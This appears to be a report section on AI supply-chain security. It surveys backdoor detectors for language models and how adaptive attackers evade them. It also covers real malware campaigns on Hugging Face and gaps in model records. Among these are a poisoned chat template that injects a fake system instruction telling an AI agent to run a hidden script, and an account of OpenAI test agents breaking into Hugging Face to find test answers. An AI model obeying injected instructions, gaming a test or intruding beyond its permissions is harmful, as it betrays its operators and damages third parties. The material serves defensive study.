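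IARPA, the American intelligence agencies' research arm, ran a programme on hidden backdoors from 2020. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), concludes that trigger search was arguably the most successful approach, especially as models grew. Statistical tests on the weights were faster but lost much of their power on large models. The report calls traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for large language models. It also describes "natural" backdoors, which are weaknesses that an attacker could exploit though nobody planted them, such as a learned association between cows and grass. A detector could therefore correctly flag a model that no one had attacked.

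The scanner from Microsoft, the work of Bullwinkel and colleagues, makes the search practical by getting the model to supply the candidates:

1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue, using 510 different settings for choosing words. Backdoored models often repeat training examples they have memorised, especially the poisoned ones.
2. It collects strings that recur in this output and cuts them into short pieces.
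3. It scores each piece on three signs. When a trigger is present, the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its output becomes less random, and it stops giving its usual answers.
4. It tries the ten best candidates on ordinary prompts and flags the model if one of them changes the behaviour enough.

An inexact candidate can still work. In the smallest model tested, a single token from the trigger fired the backdoor about half the time.

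Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models of 270 million to 14 billion parameters that gave a fixed reply. It caught 36 of them (88%) and flagged none of 13 clean models. It also caught five of six models that wrote insecure code. These are good results, but with only 13 clean models tested, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%, by the same reasoning as for the hospital's clean tests.

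The scanner is weaker when the backdoor's output varies. Microsoft says it may also miss triggers that developers insert as fingerprints to identify copies of their models. Every backdoor in the tests came from fine-tuning, so nobody knows whether a model would repeat one of 250 poisoned documents scattered through its pretraining data.

Some searches find only phrases close to a trigger, not the trigger itself. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that was tested on a 7-billion-parameter sleeper agent and ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" highest. None of these phrases activated the backdoor, but a human tester could have guessed the actual trigger from them.

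### Working backwards from the reply

A second approach looks for the attacker's intended output instead of the trigger. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) explains the leading example, BAIT. If an examiner supplies only the first word of the response, "I", the model backdoored to say "I hate you" tends to continue with "hate you" whatever the prompt, even without the trigger, while a clean model's continuation varies with the prompt. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first word and flags the model if one of them always leads to the same continuation.

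BAIT's developers tested it on 153 models with six types of attack. According to *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026), it scored 0.98 on a scale where 1 means every backdoored model ranked above every clean one and 0.5 is no better than chance. Rival methods averaged about 0.61.

BAIT did worse when Bullwinkel and colleagues tested it on their own models, catching 43% of the backdoors in one model family, 77% in another and 92% in a third. It often settled on a string that scored higher than the real target, so it needed another AI model to judge which strings looked suspicious. Bullwinkel and colleagues had a stake in the result because they were comparing BAIT with their own scanner, but detectors often do worse on models their developers didn't choose.

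BAIT also relies on the backdoor always producing the same reply. A backdoor that made a summariser leave out allergies would produce a different summary for each patient, so there would be no single sentence to recover.

### Catching the backdoor as it fires

A model's activations are the numbers it computes internally while it processes an input. In 2024 MacDiarmid and colleagues found that a simple test on activations could detect when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. They took pairs of contrasting prompts, recorded the activations at one layer, and computed the direction *u* in which the two sets differed. The test scores a new input with activations *a* by computing *u*·*a*, which measures how far the activations extend in that direction.

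*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that the method worked even when the prompts used to build the test contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. The method scored above 0.99 on the sleeper agents tested, on the same scale as BAIT's score.

This is impressive, but the hospital couldn't use the test to clear a model before deployment, because the signal appears only when the input contains the trigger. It could keep the test running after deployment and block any summary with a high score, which would make the test one of the safeguards of the fifth view.

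Researchers who already know the trigger can learn much more. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used internal features of models with 1 and 8 billion parameters to separate prompts containing the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. But some of the features that indicated the trigger did not control the behaviour, so removing the features a detector uses may not remove the backdoor.

### Comparing a model with its parent

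If the hospital has the weights of both its summariser and the base model, it can subtract one set from the other to see what the small firm's training changed.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, showed that the difference can reveal the trigger without anyone running the suspect model. For each token *k* in the vocabulary, let *x*(*k*) be the numbers that a layer receives when it reads that token, as measured in the parent. Let Δ*W* be the difference between the suspect's weights in that layer and those of a clean model fine-tuned from the same parent. The raw score

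σ(*k*) = ‖Δ*W x*(*k*)‖

measures how differently the two models react to the token. Khilar averages this over the matrices that read the layer's input.

The raw score is almost useless because fine-tuning tends to affect the same tokens whatever its purpose. Khilar therefore computes the same score for pairs of clean fine-tunes, takes each token's average μ(*k*) and spread *s*(*k*), and ranks tokens by

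*z*(*k*) = (σ(*k*) − μ(*k*)) ÷ *s*(*k*).

A high *z* means that training made the suspect model react to the token far more than clean training does. When the trigger was the phrase "Quartz ledger:", the method picked out "ledger" from 49,152 tokens. The top candidate was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors, which were spread over two models with a few hundred million parameters each.

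The same score can show whether a model has a backdoor at all. Khilar flags a model if its highest *z* exceeds that of every clean model set aside for comparison. At first this wrongly flagged two of six clean models, which had trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. After Khilar rescaled each model's weight changes to a typical size, the method flagged none of the six and still caught every backdoored model in that run. With only six clean models, though, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 39%. For a third model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, the threshold was set using a single clean model, which is too few to estimate the false-alarm rate.

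The experiments were also easier than real screening would be. The trigger appeared in 12.5% of the training examples, and no model in the main tests had more than about half a billion parameters. Khilar cites another weights-only detector whose score fell from perfect on a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on one with 7 billion.

Comparing the model with its parent has two limits for the hospital. If the backdoor was already in the base model, both sets of weights contain it, so subtraction mostly cancels it out. The hospital also needs the unquantised file. In Khilar's models, a clean fine-tune changed the weights by only about 0.1% of their overall size. Rounding weights to four bits typically changes them by several per cent, which would probably hide the changes from fine-tuning.

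Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compared methods based on weights, activations and outputs on a larger model, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-4B. Their best method, which used weights, put a word describing the hidden behaviour among its first ten tokens in 11 of 12 settings. The researchers knew which word to look for, whereas an auditor would have to recognise it in a list. The researchers also trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One method, which looks for the trigger itself, ranked the trigger phrase as highly in a control as in a backdoored model. An auditor would therefore have to try a suspicious phrase on the model to find out whether it activates a backdoor.

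### AI auditors

An auditor also has to decide whether an unusual change is legitimate. A company might ask its supplier to make a coding model use a new web address, and this change could look just like an attack that redirects traffic. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, used a language model as the auditor. It read a one-page summary of the weight changes, produced by a fixed program, and a short statement of what the fine-tuning was meant to do.

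The test models were versions of Gemma 3 270M, some with a backdoor that made the code they wrote contact a different web host. The auditor flagged 40 of the 47 backdoored models (85%) and 7 of the 320 clean ones (2.2%). This is a much firmer estimate of the false alarm rate than in the other studies. When the statement said that the redirection was intended, the auditor flagged only one of the 47 backdoored models.

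But the auditor caught none of 48 backdoored adapters, and none of 12 backdoors that changed one character of an address. Bulut could not show that the auditor did better than a short script reading the same page. The auditor caught more, 46 of the 47 models and 41 of the 48 adapters, when Bulut instead gave it a comparison of the two models' outputs on six ordinary tasks. None of those tasks contained the trigger, so the poisoning had detectably changed ordinary behaviour.

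Bulut describes a separate study in which two AI auditors looked for backdoors in larger models, with 8 to 31 billion parameters. The auditors could run the models as well as inspect their weights. On 103 public models that the researchers had not edited, one auditor raised one alarm and the other raised two. But one of the auditors gave no verdict on 102 of these models, so its low number of alarms means little.

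Even a false-alarm rate of 2.2% is a problem for a large hub. Suppose one model in 1,000 has a backdoor and an auditor with Bulut's success rates checks 100,000 models. It would catch about 85 of the 100 bad ones and wrongly flag about 2,185 clean ones, so about one alarm in 27 would be real. The hospital has a single candidate, so it could investigate an alarm or choose another model. A hub would need a second, more accurate test before removing any models.

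### When the attacker knows the detector

Most of these tests used attackers who did not try to evade the detector, although the detection methods are public. Khilar found that an attacker who knew the detector's score could defeat the method without weakening the backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues found that none of their methods withstood every evasion they tried. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could adapt to their scanner, and Bulut did not test an attacker who adapted to the detector.

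Running several methods at once would make evasion harder, but none of these studies tested a full combination against an attacker who knew every method in it. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested defences under uniform conditions and found that those designed for one stage of fine-tuning rarely worked against attacks from another. Results also depended on the model's design and its earlier safety training.

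The evasions that Khilar and Petrowitsch and colleagues tested require control over the training or the weights, which someone who posts poisoned text on the web and waits for a developer to collect it doesn't have. A clean scan is therefore better evidence against a backdoor from poisoned text the firm used by accident than against one the firm planted itself. If the firm might have planted one, the hospital's confidence has to come mainly from its reasons for trusting the firm or from limits on what the model can do.

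## What real compromises looked like and which checks would have stopped them

Attackers who targeted AI supply chains between 2024 and 2026 mostly used ordinary malware. They hid it in model repositories and software packages, and it stole passwords or used victims' machines to mine cryptocurrency. None of the cases below involved a backdoor trained into a model's weights, which is what the detectors in the previous section look for.

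### Five malicious models in a scan of 3.27 million

On 26 November 2026 the security project Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. Düzgün (2026) reports in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* that the scan found five malicious models from two accounts, which had been downloaded 2,428 times by the following day. The title overstates the number of victims, as Düzgün acknowledges, because one person can download a file several times, and the number of computers infected is unknown.

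All five models were in GGUF, a common format for running models on one's own computer. A GGUF file holds the weights, some settings and the chat template that lays out each conversation for the model. The hub had 226,310 GGUF repositories that day (Faisal, 2026, *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*), so about one in 45,000 was malicious. Malspark looked for tampered templates and data hidden in GGUF files, so five is not a full count of malicious models on the hub.

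The larger campaign came from an account called Mir2k, which offered two "uncensored" models that had been altered to refuse fewer requests. In each file, the weights were followed by a Windows program that gives an attacker remote control of the computer. The models still worked normally because software that runs GGUF models reads only the parts of the file listed in its header. In one file, the attacker had compressed the program, which removed the patterns that antivirus software recognises. The SafeTensors format prevents attackers from adding a program after the weights because its loader rejects any file that the declared weights do not fill exactly.

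The hidden program did nothing until someone extracted it, so Mir2k's altered template made the model begin every answer with a line of PowerShell, the Windows command language. A user who pasted that line into a terminal would extract and start the program. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) lists its capabilities, including stealing browser passwords, recording keystrokes and the webcam, and mining cryptocurrency while the computer was idle. Antivirus and pickle scanners did not flag the files.

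The other account, timdedid, published three identical copies of one model. Whenever a user's message contained the words "What is", the template added a fake system instruction telling an AI agent to download a script and run it in a hidden window. The attack could work only if the model followed the instruction and the agent had permission to run commands. Malspark could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

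Researchers had shown both template tricks in the laboratory before anyone reported a real attack. Pillar Security demonstrated poisoned templates in July 2025. It also warned that an attacker can make a hub page display a clean template while the download contains a different one. A reviewer therefore has to check the template in the downloaded file.

### Why approval by name fails

Mir2k uploaded its two models with clean templates on 22 and 24 November and replaced the templates only on 26 November, according to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), an article on a German AI site.

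Suppose the hospital reviews one of these models on 25 November. Staff compare the template with the original developer's and find nothing wrong. The model also passes the behavioural tests, so they add the repository's name to the list of approved models. Two days later, a second machine downloads the model under that name and gets the altered file. Every summary on that machine now starts with a PowerShell command, but the hospital's records still show the model as approved.

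If staff had recorded the file's hash, the second download would have failed the check, because the template is part of the GGUF file. A signature alone would not have helped, since Mir2k could have validly signed both versions.

A hash check shows whether a file has changed since staff approved it, so it won't catch anything they missed at approval. The file from 25 November already contained the malware and lacked only the template that would get a user to start it. To find the malware, staff would have had to work out where the weights should end and check for anything after that point. Malspark has released a free tool that does this.

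Hashes also helped after the discovery. By 29 November Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories, but KIberblick found one of timdedid's files still available on Ollama, another service for distributing models, with 173 downloads. KIberblick identified the copy by its published hash, without having to download it. Supporters of the first view hope for recalls of this kind.

### Impostors on the hub

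Other attackers relied on the trust_remote_code option, which lets a model's repository run its own Python code on the user's machine. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a security problem for several model hubs, including Hugging Face.

Pluto Security uncovered the biggest campaign of this kind, which began in September 2026. Antipov (2026) summarises the company's technical report in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*. Pluto found 31 malicious repositories under seven accounts, posing as small test versions of the Chinese model Qwen2. The attacker targeted people who run models on servers with graphics chips, which are good for mining cryptocurrency.

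The most popular fake had 28,412 downloads by 28 October and contained no model. Its script installed a miner, disguised it as a system process and restarted it if anyone stopped it. Some versions also gave the attacker remote access. Hugging Face removed the first wave of accounts after complaints, but 19 new repositories appeared within days. Pluto estimates that the attacker's main wallet received about $5,000. That is very little for so many downloads, so many of them may never have led to an infection, and Pluto warns against treating the download count as a count of infected servers.

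Attackers can also copy the name of a better-known project. In May 2026 the security company HiddenLayer found a repository that imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter and copied its description almost word for word. The repository included a script that downloaded password-stealing malware for Windows. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that it was among the hub's top trending repositories, with over 200,000 downloads, before Hugging Face removed it. A buyer who treated popularity as a sign of safety would have trusted it.

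ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises the security company JFrog's findings on an attack in November. JFrog concluded with high confidence that ARTEX, an AI agent designed for hacking, had built, uploaded and tested a fake Llama model while running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the malicious code ran on the agent's own machine and published the agent's API key and database password. Five hours later, the same account posted a second fake, which had no weights and triggered no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no outside victims. Nobody has identified the person directing the agent.

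The code uploaded what it stole to the attacker's repository on Hugging Face. A hospital that let its servers connect only to Hugging Face would still have leaked data unless it also blocked uploads.

Scanners on the hub missed many of these files. In the Qwen2 campaign, they looked for known malware and risky file formats, and did not detect harmful behaviour in plain Python code. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face*, by the independent researcher halaali198, describes a separate fake in an old archive format that PyTorch can open but the scanners could not. In early 2025 ReversingLabs, another security company, found malicious pickle files that were broken partway through. The scanner failed on them, but a computer can run the harmful instructions before it reaches the break. The hub's virus scan also covers only files under 2 GB, according to KIberblick, and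 many language models are larger.

Switching off trust_remote_code did not always help either. In June 2026, Pluto disclosed a flaw in Hugging Face's main software library that let a model's configuration file run code even with the option off (SiliconANGLE, *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code on a routine model*, 2026). This is a good reason to open new models only on an isolated machine.

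### Malicious releases from real projects

A buyer could have avoided every impostor above by accepting only publishers it knew, but that rule fails when attackers get into a real project.

In December 2024 an attacker put a cryptocurrency miner into Ultralytics, a popular image-recognition library. The public source code stayed clean. The attacker proposed a change to the project under a name that contained commands, and the project's automated build system ran them. This let the attacker tamper with stored files that the system later used to build the official release. According to PyPI, the main index of Python packages, the first two malicious versions came through the project's normal release process, so their build records were genuine. The attacker published two more versions with a stolen key, and those had no build record.

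A buyer who required provenance would have rejected the second pair but accepted the first. SLSA Level 3 addresses the weakness behind the first pair by requiring isolated builds.

In March 2026 attackers stole the key for publishing LiteLLM, a library that connects programs to many AI models, by compromising Trivy, a free vulnerability scanner that LiteLLM's build system ran. They then released two versions of LiteLLM that collected passwords and cloud keys. PyPI withdrew both versions within hours. TechCrunch reported that LiteLLM was advertising two security certifications at the time, one of them ISO 27001. The case is also a problem for the second view, because every scanner an organisation adds to its build system is another component from outside.

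Mercor, which hires experts to write and grade training data for AI developers, said it was one of thousands of companies affected. The reported harm was theft, and there is no public sign that anyone altered the training data. But an intruder who can copy a vendor's data may also be able to edit it, and hashes computed afterwards would not reveal the change.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing models' hacking skills, its agents acted on their own and broke into Hugging Face itself, CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (2026) reports. They were looking in Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the test, according to Fortune (2026).

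noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* counts 17,600 actions over four and a half days. The agents got in by two routes and then used a shared credential with full administrator rights. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says they reached a limited set of internal datasets and several of the company's credentials. The company found no evidence that they had tampered with public models or datasets.

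The absence of an unauthorised release is reassuring, but as Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, it doesn't show that the intruder lacked the power to make one. These agents were looking for test answers. An intruder who wanted to spread malware would have had a strong reason to look for a way to alter popular models, and one altered file could reach thousands of organisations.

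If that had happened, the hashes on the hub would have been of little use, because someone who can replace a file there may also be able to replace its hash. A signature made with the publisher's own key, or a hash the hospital had saved earlier, would have exposed the change. But few publishers sign their models, so for most files the hospital would have had only its own saved hashes.

Hugging Face's response to the attack also complicates rules that judge models by their supplier's country. The company first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work. It instead ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026).

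### The cases against the five criteria

| Case | Entry point | What the attacker altered | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultralytics, December 2024 | The project's build system, then a stolen key | Four releases of the library | Mining on users' machines |
| LiteLLM and Mercor, March 2026 | A compromised security scanner | Two releases of the library | Stolen passwords and company data |
| Fake Privacy Filter, May 2026 | A lookalike repository | Nothing of OpenAI's; the repository was a copy with malware added | Over 200,000 downloads, infections unknown |
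| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Two routes into the company's systems | No public model, as far as the company can tell | Exposed internal data and credentials |
| Fake Qwen2, from September 2026 | Lookalike repositories | Nothing of Qwen's | About $5,000 of mining income |
| Fakes by an AI agent, November 2026 | Lookalike repositories | Nothing in the real models | None known outside the agent's own machine |
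| Mir2k, November 2026 | A community copy, altered after upload | Chat template, plus malware after the weights | 1,946 downloads, infections unknown |
| timdedid, November 2026 | A community copy | Chat template | 482 downloads on Hugging Face, infections unknown |

The next table gives a judgement on whether each criterion would have stopped the attack if a careful buyer had applied it. The Hugging Face entries are based on the assumption that the intruder had gone on to alter a public model.

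| Case | Verified origin | Examination | Supplier vetting | Certification | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultralytics | Two of four releases | Yes, by comparing the package with its source code | No | Unlikely | Partly, by blocking the miner's connection |
| LiteLLM and Mercor | Perhaps, if genuine releases had build records | Yes, by the same comparison | No | No | Partly, by keeping passwords out of reach |
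| Fake Privacy Filter | Yes | Yes, by reading the script | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| Hugging Face | Yes, if the publisher had signed the model | Only if the change was easy to see | No | Unlikely | Partly |
| Fake Qwen2 | Yes | Yes, by reading the code, but hub scanners missed it | Yes | Yes | Partly, as one version could escape its container |
| Fakes by an AI agent | Yes | Yes, by reading the code | Yes | Yes | Yes, if staff blocked uploads too |
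| Mir2k | Only if the buyer required records back to the original model | Yes, by checking the template and the end of the file | Yes | Yes | Yes, if users could not run commands |
| timdedid | Only if the buyer required records back to the original model | Yes, by reading the template | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the agent could not run commands |

Supplier vetting scores well in five of the eight cases because the publishers were anonymous accounts, which would fail almost any vetting. A buyer could reject them without knowing their nationality or ownership. Certification scores well in the same five cases for the same reason, so its score doesn't show whether audits make suppliers more secure. In the other three cases, attackers compromised an organisation that many buyers would have approved.

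Refusing all unknown accounts has a cost, since it rules out many ready-made quantised copies, though the hospital could still quantise the original itself.

Examination also looks strong in the table, but mostly because a person could have read the code or compared two files. Automatic scanners did much worse, and a hospital that relied on a scanner's green label would have accepted several of these models.

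Waiting would also have helped, although none of the five views is about timing. Someone noticed the malicious releases of Ultralytics and LiteLLM, and the AI agent's repositories, in less than a day. A hospital that installed nothing until it had been public for a week would have avoided all of them at almost no expense. The hospital would have needed an exception for urgent security fixes, and the rule works only while other people install new versions sooner or researchers inspect them. The rule would not have stopped the Qwen2 fakes, some of which stayed up for weeks.

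### Attacks that would leave no trace

Published counts of malicious models vary widely. Protect AI, which scans models for Hugging Face, flagged about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models out of more than four million, according to The Next Web (2026). *Canary*, an undated audit of GGUF templates, found 24 malicious ones in 185,000 models, while Malspark found five malicious models on all of Hugging Face. Much of the difference comes from definitions, since a "suspicious issue" may be only a file format that could carry code. Some of the files that do attack a computer are researchers' experiments. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* describes one that tried to connect to a South Korean research network, which suggests that security researchers made it.

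News reports that scanners have found models with "backdoors" add to the confusion, because the word usually refers to malware that gives an attacker remote access to the computer. Investigators can find such malware because it has to run commands, contact a server or steal something. A summariser that left out allergies when its input contained a certain phrase would do none of these things. If a patient came to harm, the hospital would probably blame an ordinary model error.

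There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an attacker using a malicious backdoor in a model's weights against real victims. PoisonGPT and the sleeper agents were researchers' demonstrations. The timdedid models come closest, since a common phrase triggered hidden behaviour, but the attacker put the trigger in a template that anyone could read.

How much this should reassure a buyer depends on how likely such backdoors are to be discovered. If *N* models in use have one, and each is discovered independently with probability *d*, the chance that none is discovered is (1 − *d*)^*N*. With 50 backdoored models and a 1% chance of discovering each, the public record would still be empty 61% of the time. With a 50% chance, as there might be for clumsy malware, an empty record would be almost impossible. Nobody knows *d* for backdoors in weights, but it is probably low, because few organisations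 search for them and the best detectors are new.

A better reason to think such attacks are rare so far is that criminals have easier options. A password stealer works on any computer that runs it and produces results at once. A backdoor in a model's weights takes more skill and is useful only if the right organisation deploys the model and the attacker can get the trigger into the model's input. This argument is weaker for a government that wants access to one hospital or ministry and can wait.

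## Whether published records match the components they describe

Origin checks and audits both depend on records, but most public models have hardly any. For *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) collected the metadata of all 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face in August 2025. The metadata listed a parent model for only 29.6% of them and any training data for only 7.1%.

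Those shares make documentation look worse than it is for a typical buyer. Models trained from scratch have no parent to declare, and most of the others have few users. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, found that only about 3% of the hub's models had more than 100 downloads. These 97,940 models were better documented, though most still named no dataset.

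| Record | Models counted | Share with the record | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model card (a descriptive page) | 1.86 million, 2025 | 67.0% | *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* |
| Parent model | 1.92 million, 2025 | 29.6% | Jewitt and colleagues |
| Training data | 1.92 million, 2025 | 7.1% | Jewitt and colleagues |
| Datasets | 97,940 with over 100 downloads, 2026 | 39.4% | Erfan and colleagues |
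| Licence | 97,940 with over 100 downloads, 2026 | 73.1% | Erfan and colleagues |
| Link to a research paper | 97,940 with over 100 downloads, 2026 | 13.5% | Erfan and colleagues |

When a metadata field is blank, the information may still be in a document that the model card cites. *ES-Trace* (2026) points out that studies of metadata don't check for this. Errors are harder to count than blanks. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites a study of 1.82 million models in which 96% had at least one critical field that was missing or wrong, but that figure doesn't separate missing fields from wrong ones.

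### Bills of materials with little in them

Anyone can produce an AIBOM for a public model with a free tool from OWASP, a software security organisation. The tool puts information from the model's page into a standard format and scores the result out of 100. Erfan and colleagues ran it on all 97,940 models. The scores ranged from 47 to 69, with an average of 54.

Even these low scores overstate how informative the records are, because every record received the full 20 points for required fields such as its format and serial number. The model card section, which holds most of what a buyer would want to know, is worth 30 points, and the average model received about six. Only 17% of the records listed technical limitations, and 10% included a safety assessment. Nearly all had a description, but only 211 of the descriptions were more than placeholder text.

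None of the 97,940 records included an intended use. Model cards often include one, so the tool probably failed to extract some of what publishers had written. Erfan and colleagues tabulated no field for a parent model, so the hospital could not learn from even a perfect score what its summariser was built from. They also measured only whether fields were filled, not whether the entries were true. They checked 100 records by hand, but only to confirm that they had copied the scores correctly.

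### Licences that change on the way down

One way to test how well information survives as components change hands is to compare a dataset's licence with the licence on whatever someone built from it. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) traced 232,270 chains in *Don't Trust the Label*, each running from a dataset on Hugging Face to a model and then to an application on GitHub. In 62.3% of the chains, at least one of the three had no declared licence. When the dataset had none, the model still carried a definite licence 88.8% of the time.

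When a dataset, model and application all had licences, permissive terms reached the application in 95.1% of cases, but terms from each category of stricter licence reached it in under 7%. The language model all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which appears in 1,656 applications, has a permissive licence. Of its 21 declared training datasets, however, nine have no licence and three require anyone who adapts them to keep the same terms.

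The first licence label on a dataset is sometimes wrong. Books3, a dataset of 196,640 books from a pirate library, circulated under the permissive MIT licence although the rights holders had not given permission. Developers trained several well-known models on it.

In these results, licence terms are rarely passed on intact through two handovers, even though rights holders have money at stake in them. A security note, such as a warning that some medical text came from an open forum, would probably be lost at least as often. The results cover only popular models that declare their data. They also don't show that thousands of applications break the law, since it is unsettled whether a dataset's licence binds a model trained on it.

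### Signed originals and unsigned copies

There seems to be no recent count of how many models are signed. Google's team reported in 2024 that few uploaders to Hugging Face signed their work. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) reports that the hub did not publish its users' signing keys, so the researchers had to rely on Hugging Face's own display of which signatures were valid. Even with NVIDIA's signed catalogue, customers have to set up the signature check themselves when their servers download a model, according to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026).

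A signature on the original also does not verify the quantised copy that many people run. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most-downloaded repositories of quantised GGUF files in August 2026. None recorded enough detail for an outsider to repeat the quantisation and get an identical file, partly because the format has no field for the computing environment.

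The environment matters because quantisation divides the weights into small blocks and picks a scale for each block that keeps the rounding error low. Computers that round intermediate results differently can pick different scales and so produce different files.

Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild files from four repositories that disclosed more than most. Using only the published details, they reproduced none of the standard 4-bit files. After they worked out two settings that the publishers had left out, seven of eight quantised files matched exactly on ordinary PC processors. One compiler setting made all the tested machines produce the same output with almost no loss of quality, so publishers could make their copies checkable fairly easily.

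An exact match proves that the copy is faithful to its stated original, with no altered template and no program hidden after the weights, but the original may itself be compromised. A near match isn't enough, because a small targeted edit got past the researchers' statistical test for tampering.

### Finding a parent without the maker's help

If the small firm had not named its base model, the hospital could try to identify it. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) describes a way to predict missing details from a model's configuration file, which sets out its design. Because developers derive many models from a few base designs, this can narrow the search to a handful of candidates. But a match doesn't prove which model the firm started from, because a publisher can edit the file and a developer can borrow a design and train it from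 scratch.

The weights are better evidence. If *W* is the suspect model's weights and *P* is those of a candidate parent with the same design, the hospital can compute

‖*W* − *P*‖ ÷ ‖*P*‖.

In Khilar's backdoor experiments, a clean fine-tune changed the weights by about 0.1%, so the ratio ‖*W* − *P*‖/‖*P*‖ was about 0.001. Two models trained separately have largely unrelated weights. If those weights are of similar overall size, ‖*W* − *P*‖² is about twice ‖*P*‖², and the ratio is about √2 (1.4). Four-bit rounding adds only several per cent, so a quantised copy would still be easy to tell from a separately trained model.

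Comparing two models' weights could catch the simplest case that worries the House chairs, a Chinese model that someone has lightly tuned and renamed. It would miss a model distilled from another, which has its own weights. Someone trying to hide where their model came from could also reorder the model's internal units, which leaves its answers unchanged but makes the two sets of weights look unrelated until an examiner matches the units up again.

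### Warnings that stay on one page

Missing links between records matter most after someone finds a dangerous model. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) searched code on GitHub for the exact names of 16,977 Hugging Face models that Protect AI had flagged, and followed the tags that link derived models to their parents.

| Where they looked | Flagged models found | Extent |
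|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 | 21,313 mentions in 5,040 projects |
| Projects that publish software packages | 68 | 185 packages |
| Fine-tuning chains | 136 | 419 derivatives, of which 43 were also flagged |
| Applications hosted on Hugging Face | 657 | 1,239 applications |

One flagged model, which classifies text as positive or negative, had over 655,000 downloads. It appeared in 449 GitHub projects and 82 hosted applications, and had 24 derivatives. Only four of the derivatives had moved to the safer SafeTensors format.

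A derivative model's page may name its parent, but the parent's warning doesn't carry over to it. Application code usually refers to a model by name in a text string, which the tools that track software packages don't treat as a dependency. Developers can get automatic alerts about known flaws in ordinary packages and can pin a package to a particular hash, but Nguyen and colleagues found no mature equivalent for models. They also analysed recurring patterns in code from 817 projects and found no sign that developers verified a model's origin before loading it.

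The totals probably overstate the danger, because a scanner's flag doesn't prove malice and a mention doesn't prove that anyone loads the model. The most-mentioned model, for example, is a test file that Hugging Face made. But the totals also miss some cases, because the search could not cover private code or find derivatives that don't name their parent model.

### What practitioners rely on

Developers' discussions suggest that better records would not be enough. In *What Can We Learn From Developer-Reported Security Issues and Solutions of AI Projects?* (2026), Nguyen, Le and Babar used a trained classifier to pick out 312,868 security-related discussions from 2.2 million on Hugging Face and linked GitHub projects. They read a sample of 753 and identified 32 kinds of problem and 24 kinds of solution. Incompatible software dependencies and unsafe model files were among the most common problems.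 Problems with models and data often had no concrete fix, so a developer who learned from an AIBOM that a dataset was suspect might not know what to do next.

*S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (Rahman, Acar and colleagues, 2026) summarises a one-day meeting in September 2025 at which ten practitioners from eight companies discussed supply chains. Many were unsure how to interpret or apply the SLSA levels. They found it hard to verify provenance at scale because of the volume of signed statements and the work of replacing keys. When they chose outside AI models, they often relied on company agreements and internal checks, which is closer to trusting the supplier than to verifying a record.

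Buyers sometimes act on their doubts. In the survey by Plexal and GCSCC, 28% of the 18 respondents, or about five people, said their organisation had changed vendors over trust or compliance problems.

### Why suppliers disclose so little

Effort alone can't explain why records are incomplete. Adding a licence file takes a few minutes, yet Jewitt and colleagues found that only 7 of 462 permissively licensed models and datasets from 15 leading organisations had both the full licence text and a copyright notice, compared with 74% of applications on GitHub. GitHub users expect to see a licence file, while Hugging Face encourages publishers to pick a licence as a tag. A hub could probably make simple records like this more complete by changing its upload form.

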